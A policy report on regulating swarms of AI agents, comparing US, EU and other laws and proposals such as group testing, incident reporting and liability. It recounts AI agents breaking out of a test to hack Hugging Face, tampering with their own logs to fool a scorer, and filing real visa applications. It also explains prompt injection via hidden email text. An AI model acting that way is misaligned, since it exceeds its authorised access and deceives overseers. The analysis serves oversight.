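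The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) would require agents to pass a behavioural safety test before they may act in sensitive settings. The test would screen out some unsafe agents, but an agent that passes can still be hijacked later. Hayum and colleagues cite research in which attackers who kept adapting their methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against 12 defences originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

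Checks on individual actions can limit the damage. Suppose an agent has permission to answer an email, and hidden text in that email tells it to send the reply, with the user's calendar, to a stranger. The agent's identity and its permission to send email are both valid. A system called CaMeL, which Hayum and colleagues describe, tracks where each piece of data came from and uses ordinary code to check it before the agent acts. If the stranger's address isn't on an approved list, the code blocks the message, however convincing the hidden text was. This works only if someone writes good rules, and a rule that detects a subtly false summary is hard to write.

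Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one. NIST recommends a method called proof of possession, in which the agent must also show that it holds a matching private key. This stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not one who controls the agent and can make it sign anything.

Short credential lifetimes also help. On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first exposed private configuration data. A token valid for ten minutes and exposed at the start would have expired before anyone else could read it on the board, although the agent that found it could have used it immediately.

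An attacker can get around a per-agent limit by using many identities. If a service allows each agent 100 requests an hour, an attacker with 1,000 identities gets 100,000. Limiting the responsible party instead of the agent fixes this, unless the attacker can register as many different parties. A higher registration fee would make that more expensive. 1,000 identities cost $1,000 at $1 each but $50,000 at $50 each, which is ten times the estimated cost of the whole campaign against online shops in September. Honest small operators would pay the same fee, but they would need only one identity.

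**Human approval.** Asking a person to approve risky actions doesn't scale well. If 1,000 agents each ask five times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, answering them takes almost 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than five people. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. But if an agent takes 50 actions and shows a person only three, Hayum and colleagues say, this creates only an illusion of oversight. Alternatively, a person can approve a plan at the start, as Ines did, and software can enforce the plan's limits.

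### Least privilege for a group

Limiting each token doesn't automatically limit what the tokens allow together. Ines's planning agent could request three hotel tokens worth €400 each. Each is within the €900 limit of the trip token, but together they allow €1,200 of spending. The token server has to keep a running total and refuse the third.

Agents' spending limits are easy to add up, but their other permissions combine in less obvious ways. For example, an agent that reads text from strangers and an agent that edits software become dangerous together once the first can send requests to the second.

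An operator can catch this by listing the combinations of permissions that no group of connected agents should have. If *F* is one such combination, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the permissions of *n* agents that can reach one another, the group passes the check if *F* is not contained in *P*₁ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ. Here *F* would be the permissions to read strangers' text and to edit software. If a group fails, the operator can separate the agents, remove a permission or put a barrier between them, such as software that passes on only a few fixed types of request. The operator has to repeat the check whenever an agent gains a permission or a new connection.

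Combining information can be as risky as combining actions. If one agent is allowed to see executives' calendars, another their travel expenses and a third which lawyers the company has hired, together they could work out that the company is planning a secret merger. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge how sensitive data is once an agent has combined it, and whether the user has permission to see the result. Neither judgement is easy to automate, because no single file contains the secret.

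The check also depends on knowing which agents can reach one another. A list of approved chat channels would have missed OpenAI's package store, so operators need to include every place where one agent can write and another can read.

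## What governments and financial supervisors have done

Most government AI rules apply to developers, models or products. They cover a swarm only indirectly, through the company that built the model, runs the agents or sells the software they use. In the United States, most federal measures are voluntary or still proposals. The European Union has binding laws, but some of the most relevant parts don't apply yet.

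### The US executive order and the export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also directs the government to work with industry and critical infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

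On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a binding order under export-control law, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, note that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

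Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion, but that the government kept the resulting rulebook private and smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government tests groups of agents or only single models.

Export controls can deny a whole class of users access to a model, but they can't stop one swarm of agents and leave the rest running.

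### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

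On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

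The accord's supporters call it "morally binding", a phrase Casovan quotes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise and may be embarrassed, but the accord imposes no fine.

Whether the accord addresses the risk from swarms depends on the control standards due in January. An auditor who checked only how a model behaves by itself would have missed OpenAI's shared package store, but might have found it by also checking which agents could reach one another. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which raises the same doubt about independence as the METR and Redwood investigation, whose scope OpenAI chose.

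### State laws

The binding US laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state applies it is likely to influence other governments.

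These laws leave much of the detail to developers. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't test the models itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California normally gives them 15 days.

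The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out such deception.

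Harm from a swarm could also fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because the state laws count harm that arises from a "single incident". The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act did the same. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

If a swarm broke into 2,000 small companies and cost each of them $1 million, the total damage would be $2 billion, but the developer's lawyers could argue that these were 2,000 separate incidents, each a thousandth of the size the law requires. A court might well treat the whole campaign as one incident. The Great American AI Act draft avoided the argument by leaving out the words "single incident".

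### The three bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI as of early December, none of which is law.

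| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Transparency and verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before release or internal use |

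All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the week OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

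According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would require anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit.

Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This matters because OpenAI's agents were running inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

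In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment, measures that keep a model inside its test environment, to the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that the Hugging Face intrusion prompted the idea. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, but Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined her.

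The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government require human oversight of AI development and limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, whether one agent or 700 caused the harm. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

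The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face attack. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given how fast AI is developing.

A narrower, bipartisan bill would address problems that the July intrusion exposed. It would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents and set safeguards for federal agencies' own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

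The other, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, covers sharing information about AI threats. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) says it is modelled on a law that has helped companies and government share information about cyber threats for a decade. Easier sharing might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their cases sooner, but they would still have had to know what to compare.

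### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most capable models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. But it has no separate category for agents. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* explains that an operator's duties depend on how it uses an agent, not on how the agent works. For example, an agent counts as high-risk when it screens job applicants but usually doesn't when it writes software, even though it may then have much more power over computer systems.

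Other laws also apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists, among others, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the revised rules on product liability. The table covers the duties most directly related to agents' security. It includes a 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which had been due to take effect in August 2026.

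| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable models | The model's developer | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's provider and operator | Provide human oversight, keep logs, protect the system | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
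| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026, with most other duties from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Operators of important services | Manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents | Member states had to apply it from October 2024 |

These duties apply to a developer, a product or a service, so none of them requires an operator to test a group of agents together. The closest provision is in the Commission's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models, which says that developers should consider whether a model tends to collude or conflict with other AI systems.

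The Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in software, but a hijacked agent may cause harm even when its software has no flaw. Forkast points out that the EU now collects reports about vulnerable products that contain agents but has no equivalent system for reporting the agents' behaviour. The AI Act has a similar weakness, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*. It requires providers to guard against attacks including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model, but does not list prompt injection.

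### The gap Carnegie Europe identifies

Csernatoni and Pawlak think the EU's problem is that its rules fit AI agents poorly, not that it has too few. European law was built around human attackers and predictable software. A certifier can test ordinary software before sale and expect it to behave the same way afterwards, but an agent that passes the same test may behave less safely once its operator gives it a new tool or it reads an untrusted web page.

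Agents that already have legitimate access are also a danger. Csernatoni and Pawlak give an example that involved no attacker. For weeks, a bug led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails, even though companies had set up controls to prevent it. The controls were made for ordinary software, not for an assistant with broad access to everyone's messages.

They also argue that the EU relies too much on the companies that develop models and too little on the organisations that use them. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't decide which databases a hospital's agents may open. They propose several remedies:

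- Operators would monitor agents while they run, limit what they may do, log their actions and be able to suspend them.
- Companies and authorities would share reports of unusual agent behaviour and use common standards to classify failures.
- Governments would set minimum security requirements for agents in critical sectors.
- Authorities would be able to cut attackers off from the AI models, cloud computing, hosting and payment services they depend on.

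Common reporting would be the most useful of these against swarms. A hospital that sees one agent misbehave might treat it as a malfunction, but an authority that received the same report from 50 hospitals could recognise a campaign.

The criticism is slightly too broad. Developers of the most capable models already have continuing duties after release, and from December 2027 operators of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep logs. The gap is clearest for ordinary agents that write code, manage servers or answer email. These agents seldom count as high-risk, but many of the 2026 incidents involved this kind of work. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that this exclusion will cover some of the most powerful hacking agents.

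### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian ministers have expressed concern about agents, but their statements don't bind companies. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that the country's cyber defences were "likely" to be breached and called for more action on unauthorised agent activity (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*).

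Existing law still applies to agents used in Britain. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) warns that companies may face several overlapping UK and EU regimes, depending on what an agent does, where it operates and who uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by saying the concern was "not new", although models were getting closer to being able to do such things. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes him alongside experts who want more regulation. One of them, Carmi Levy, called the current situation fairly benign because "no one's systems are really being broken into". However, Hugging Face lost private data and had intruders on 41 of its servers.

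### China and the incident channel with the United States

China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, cover services offered to the public but not a company's internal experiments. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, often within four hours. These rules would apply to a company attacked by a swarm, but they don't restrict the swarm itself.

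On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These measures are still only planned, and they concern AI systems in general.

After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

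A quick call through an incident channel could prevent retaliation if a swarm attacked across the border. A Chinese company that, like Hugging Face, could not tell whose agents had attacked it might suspect the US government. But US officials could pass on only what they knew. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Had the victim been Chinese, US officials asked before then would probably have denied any involvement in good faith.

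The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* uses the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents to argue for a much broader agreement between the two countries.

### Why financial supervisors look at the whole system

Banks owe one another money, so a problem at one can quickly spread to others. Financial supervisors therefore already watch for risks to the whole financial system, and they have started to watch for such risks from AI agents.

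The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), written with a Cambridge research initiative, sets out this approach most fully. The authority supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre, but the paper is research and creates no new requirements.

A bank has to fix a weakness before an attacker uses it. After a software maker releases a fix, the bank must still install it and check that it worked. Banks with old systems may need much longer to do this than attackers need to exploit the weakness.

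Banks with different suppliers can fail together if those suppliers share a model, cloud provider or identity service. No bank can see this shared dependence from its own contracts, and a national supervisor may also miss it if the shared supplier is abroad.

A bank has to control the combined effect of its agents' actions as well as which actions they may take. For example, agents allowed to freeze suspicious accounts could freeze 40,000 accounts on payday, which nobody intended even though each freeze was permitted.

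After an attack, a bank has to know which of its records are correct before it can safely resume work. Suppose its agents make 50,000 payments overnight and the bank discovers in the morning that an attacker had hijacked some of the agents. Restoring the previous evening's records would erase the legitimate payments along with the fraudulent ones, so the bank has to identify the fraudulent ones while customers wait for their money.

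Defensive actions can also spread trouble. Suppose bank A owes bank B €100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes D the same amount. A sees its agents behaving strangely and sensibly disconnects from the payment system for a day. If B needed A's money to pay C, and C needed B's money to pay D, €300 million goes unpaid, although only A had a security problem. If many banks used the same agents and disconnected at once, the shortage could be far larger than the damage from the attack.

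The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, warned in a 2024 report on AI about dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks and unreliable models. According to the Dubai authority, the board has more recently highlighted how frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. The board can recommend measures but can't impose them, so national authorities have to turn its advice into rules.

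The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is already binding, lets supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. It also requires major financial firms to let skilled testers attack their live systems as real attackers would. The consultancy Kroll argues in *Regulatory Cliff Edge* that, after the GTG-1002 campaign, these tests should imitate attacks by autonomous agents. Kroll has an interest in more testing, but its reasoning is sound because the law requires testers to copy the methods of advanced attackers. However, testing a single bank wouldn't show what happens when several disconnect on the same day.

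### How the rules would have applied to the July intrusion

The table applies these rules to the July intrusion, including those not yet in force at the time, to show how much they would require in practice.

| Rule | Testing | Report | Outside investigation | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No, voluntary | No | No | No |
| US export controls | No | No | No | Possible |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | No | No, although it promises audits | No |
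| California's SB 53 | Yes, under OpenAI's own framework | Doubtful | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the research model | Doubtful | Possible since 2 August | Possible since 2 August |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | No | Arguable, by the package store's maker | No | No |

More testing would not necessarily have helped, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. ExploitGym is the kind of test that these rules encourage. OpenAI needed a secure place to run the test and a way to notice that its agents were communicating. Subramanyam's containment proposal comes closest to meeting those needs. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested the research model before OpenAI used it internally, but they might have tested one agent at a time.

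The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would probably not have covered the research model, because the requirement applies before release and OpenAI never meant to release that model.

California's law was in force, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued either way about whether it had to report the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was almost certainly far below $1 billion. The deception clause might have applied, since some agents tampered with records of their own actions. But they mostly did so to fool an automated scorer, and the clause requires behaviour that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

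Even a clear duty to report within 15 days would not have led to an earlier warning. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July, and the deadline would have been 4 August.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents such as deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. It is debatable whether 41 compromised servers count. The Act also largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never put on the European market.

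The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty may not cover flaws exploited by AI agents. JFrog, which makes the package store, learned of the exploited flaw from OpenAI in July, two months before the duty began. The duty applies when a "malicious actor" has exploited a flaw without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not given its agents permission, but a lawyer might question whether an agent trying to get a high test score is a malicious actor.

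Hugging Face, as the victim, might have had to report the incident. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell the authorities about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, so that duty would depend on whether the stolen files contained personal data. NIS2 would require an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident if Hugging Face's services fell within its scope.

Reports would have been most useful before the attack, when OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June. Laws that require reports only after serious harm would not have covered those signs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have, because it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. But OpenAI's on-call staff had decided that the run did not need to stop, so the company might not have judged the risk catastrophic.

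The public currently learns about many such events only because companies choose to disclose them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and that Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies in May.

None of the rules in force in July would have required an outside investigation. METR and Redwood's researchers examined the records because OpenAI invited them. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It gained these powers 20 days after the attack ended. They would be much easier to use against GPT-5.6 Sol than against a research model. The proposed US review board could fill this gap if Congress gave it the power to demand records. The United States had a Cyber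 Safety Review Board, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

Export controls are the only US power in the table that could have halted a model, and the order against Anthropic showed that they can apply to a company's own employees. But they apply only to foreign nationals, so OpenAI's American staff could have continued the tests. An emergency order under the SAFE AI Act would have been more direct.

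The government can use either power only if it knows what to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, so officials would have had about two days to discover the attack, trace it and issue an order. They would have had a better chance between 5 July, when OpenAI found evidence that someone had taken over its package store, and 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing. But no rule then in force clearly required OpenAI to tell them about the evidence.

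## Proposed rules for swarms and the arguments over them

Governments have written few rules for groups of agents, but researchers and commentators have proposed several, from a ban on large swarms to rules for the systems in which agents interact.

### A limit on the number of agents

The simplest proposal is a legal ban on large swarms, which Davenport (2026) calls for in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*. Davenport, who has co-written a book about agents, doesn't oppose them in general but argues that a person has to check what they do, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at once.

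The Navier–Stokes effort suggests this estimate is reasonable. Nobody could have read the 500 messages a minute that its agents exchanged, but ten agents working at the same rate would exchange only about 30 an hour. Ten agents also form only 45 pairs to watch, while the 1,200 on the July message board formed about 719,000.

A limit on the number of agents would mainly reduce unintended harm and keep a hijacked agent from reaching many others. It would do less against criminals. AI companies could refuse to run more than a set number of agents for one customer, but they can't control models that criminals run on their own computers.

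Counting the agents can be difficult. Suppose the limit is ten, and a coordinator keeps eight helpers running at a time for eight hours, with a new helper replacing each one after five minutes. The operator runs the same setup on five accounts, and all the agents save their results in one shared folder.

| What the rule counts | Number of agents | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Running at once on one account | 9 | Yes |
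| Running at once on all five accounts | 45 | No |
| Started in a day on one account | 769 | No |
| Started in a day on all five accounts | 3,845 | No |

An AI company can most easily count the agents running at once on one account, and that is the only count that stays below ten. If the operator spread the accounts over five AI companies, no company could see the accounts at the other four.

Counting every agent started would catch this operator, but also many harmless operators whose helpers each only summarise a file. The rule would also be easy to get around. As Newport describes it, a helper is little more than a fresh prompt, so a programmer could have one agent work through all 768 prompts in turn and stay within any limit.

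The law would also have to define when agents belong to the same swarm. IBM's *AI agent sprawl* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. If swarms were limited to ten agents, such a company would need at least 15,000 groups, and would have to be sure that no two groups could communicate. That may be hard to ensure, since OpenAI mistakenly thought it had separated its agents in July.

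Davenport might reply that a company unable to count its agents shouldn't be running so many. Davenport also rejects the main alternative, having agents monitor one another, and notes that the Google DeepMind researchers who favour it admit that nobody has worked out how to do it. That criticism is fair, but a numerical threshold would probably work better as a trigger for other duties than as a ban. For example, an operator with more than 100 connected agents might have to test them together and keep detailed logs. A miscount would then create some paperwork rather than make useful work illegal.

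### Safety tests for whole groups

Developers mostly test one model at a time, which can miss behaviour that appears only in a group. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference by itself, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

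METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising than the usual check on a single model at its public release. METR was describing its own project to its funders, so it had reason to be enthusiastic. But the July attack supports the argument, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Testing agents as a group could address all three sources of harm. Testers could divide a harmful job among the agents, plant an instruction in something one of them reads, or give the group an impossible task and watch what it does. The outside auditors that the largest developers have promised to hire could check the results. Regulators would find it harder to reach ordinary companies that connect agents from several suppliers, although only those companies can test their combination.

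Full-scale tests would be very expensive. To be 95 percent confident that a group fails less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, and each run uses the whole group. At $15 million a run, the public price of the Navier–Stokes effort, the tests would cost $4.5 billion. The result would apply only to the combination of models, tools and connections tested.

Smaller experiments can still reveal a lot. Testers could put one hijacked agent in a group of 20 and measure how often it passes its instructions to the others, or leave an unauthorised channel open and see whether any agents use it. But these experiments would miss behaviour that needs a larger group. The July agents developed their rules about owners, holds and vetoes on a board that hundreds of them used, and a test with 20 agents might never have produced those rules.

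### Incident reports and independent investigations

Some groups of agents will fail even after passing their tests. In July METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

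METR wants investigators to find out how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

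The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had much less access, so they could describe how the agents cooperated but not establish why.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If each of the 44 incidents occupied three people for two months, investigating them all would take 22 person-years. It therefore makes sense, as METR suggests, to investigate only the worst cases in depth and quickly publish the basic facts of the others.

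METR addressed its proposal to companies, but both voluntary reporting and current laws leave gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

The White House has also begun to ask for incident reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found the real one online and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and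 put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The State Department processed none of the applications, so a law that covered only serious harm would not have required a report.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that investigators in aviation and healthcare use reports of near misses to find root causes. Most existing reporting on AI agent incidents relies on public information, which leaves out the chain of thought and other private records that would explain what happened.

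A duty to report could backfire, because a company that monitors its agents well will find more incidents and look more dangerous than one that barely checks. Aviation offers a partial answer, since American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could likewise protect companies that report early and punish those that conceal incidents or fail to look for them.

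### Liability for harm nobody intended

The threat of paying damages would give companies a reason to act on what investigators find. Newport wants regulators to place strong constraints on agents and enforce them with "stringent liability standards" for any damage the agents cause. Newport argues that OpenAI built the system that broke into Hugging Face, and that quoting the agents' reasoning is no legal defence.

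In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when most of the evidence is in the company's records. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the company's agents caused the damage.

Suppose a swarm has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a precaution costing $2 million would cut the chance to 2 percent. The precaution prevents $4 million of damage on average, so a company that pays for all the damage has good reason to take it. If victims win compensation in only one case in four, the precaution saves the company $1 million on average, which is less than its cost.

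Liability would do the most to address harm that nobody instructed the agents to cause, and would also encourage operators to protect their agents from hijacking. It would have little effect on criminals because victims can rarely find them.

Responsibility is hard to assign when several parties contributed to the harm. An agent might run on one company's model, inside another's software, for an operator that gave it too much access, and then follow an instruction that a stranger planted. The law could require the operator to compensate the victim first and then allow it to recover money from the others. The victim would not have to work out who was most at fault, but the operator would bear the cost if it could not recover the money.

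A more unusual idea is to treat the swarm itself as an agent. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interview the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the concept of "group agency", the view that a collective such as a company or state is best understood as an agent with goals. Treating a swarm this way might help a court that can't establish which of 700 agents did the damage. But a swarm, unlike a company, has no money for compensation, so some person or organisation would still have to pay.

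**Insurance.** An operator with $5 million has little reason to care whether its agents cause $10 million of damage or $500 million, because it can't pay either. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with drivers, if insurers were willing to sell it. They may not be, because a swarm could affect thousands of an insurer's customers in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time.

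Insurers have been narrowing what they cover. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Swarms make the wording of cyber insurance policies hard to apply. An insurer can't tell whether a state was behind an attack if nobody knows whose agents carried it out. A policy that covers damage by a "malicious third party" may not help a company whose own agents caused the damage. Clearer wording would help, and insurers could lower premiums for operators that take precautions, such as giving each agent its own credential. Insurers would need incident data to know which precautions work.

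### Rules for the places where agents meet

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that society should invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in training each model, though they still consider safe training essential. They give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Next time, more boats may ignore the warning. Agents trained to behave well could similarly lose out to agents that aren't.

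A harbour authority could use fines to change the boats' incentives. If ignoring the warning earns €1,000 and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed €10,000 for offenders to lose money on average. If agents misbehave, their operator would have to pay the fine. A deposit paid in advance might work better, because an operator can avoid a fine by abandoning an account and returning under another name.

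In cybersecurity, the shared environment might be a software package store, a marketplace for agent skills or a company's chat system. Its owner can control who writes to it, remove dangerous material and exclude agents that break the rules. These measures would limit the spread of hijackings and accidents, and make the system less useful to criminals.

Baronchelli would prefer to divide this power among institutions, as markets do. A stock exchange can halt trading, for example, while a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages. Baronchelli thinks agents are more likely to end up under a few large platforms than under the kind of single ruler that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to keep order. Each platform would govern its own agents tightly, but nobody would be able to settle disputes between them.

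Waiting for complaints would not be enough. Baronchelli cites an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded goods for 69 employees. Employees represented by a weaker model got worse deals. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as the others did, because they could not see the better deals they had missed.

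Rules for known meeting places also don't cover the ones that agents create themselves, such as the July message board. A broader rule could forbid agents from writing, without approval, to any system that other agents can read. The operator would still have to find all such systems, but an unexpected note would at least count as a violation.

### Whether new rules are needed

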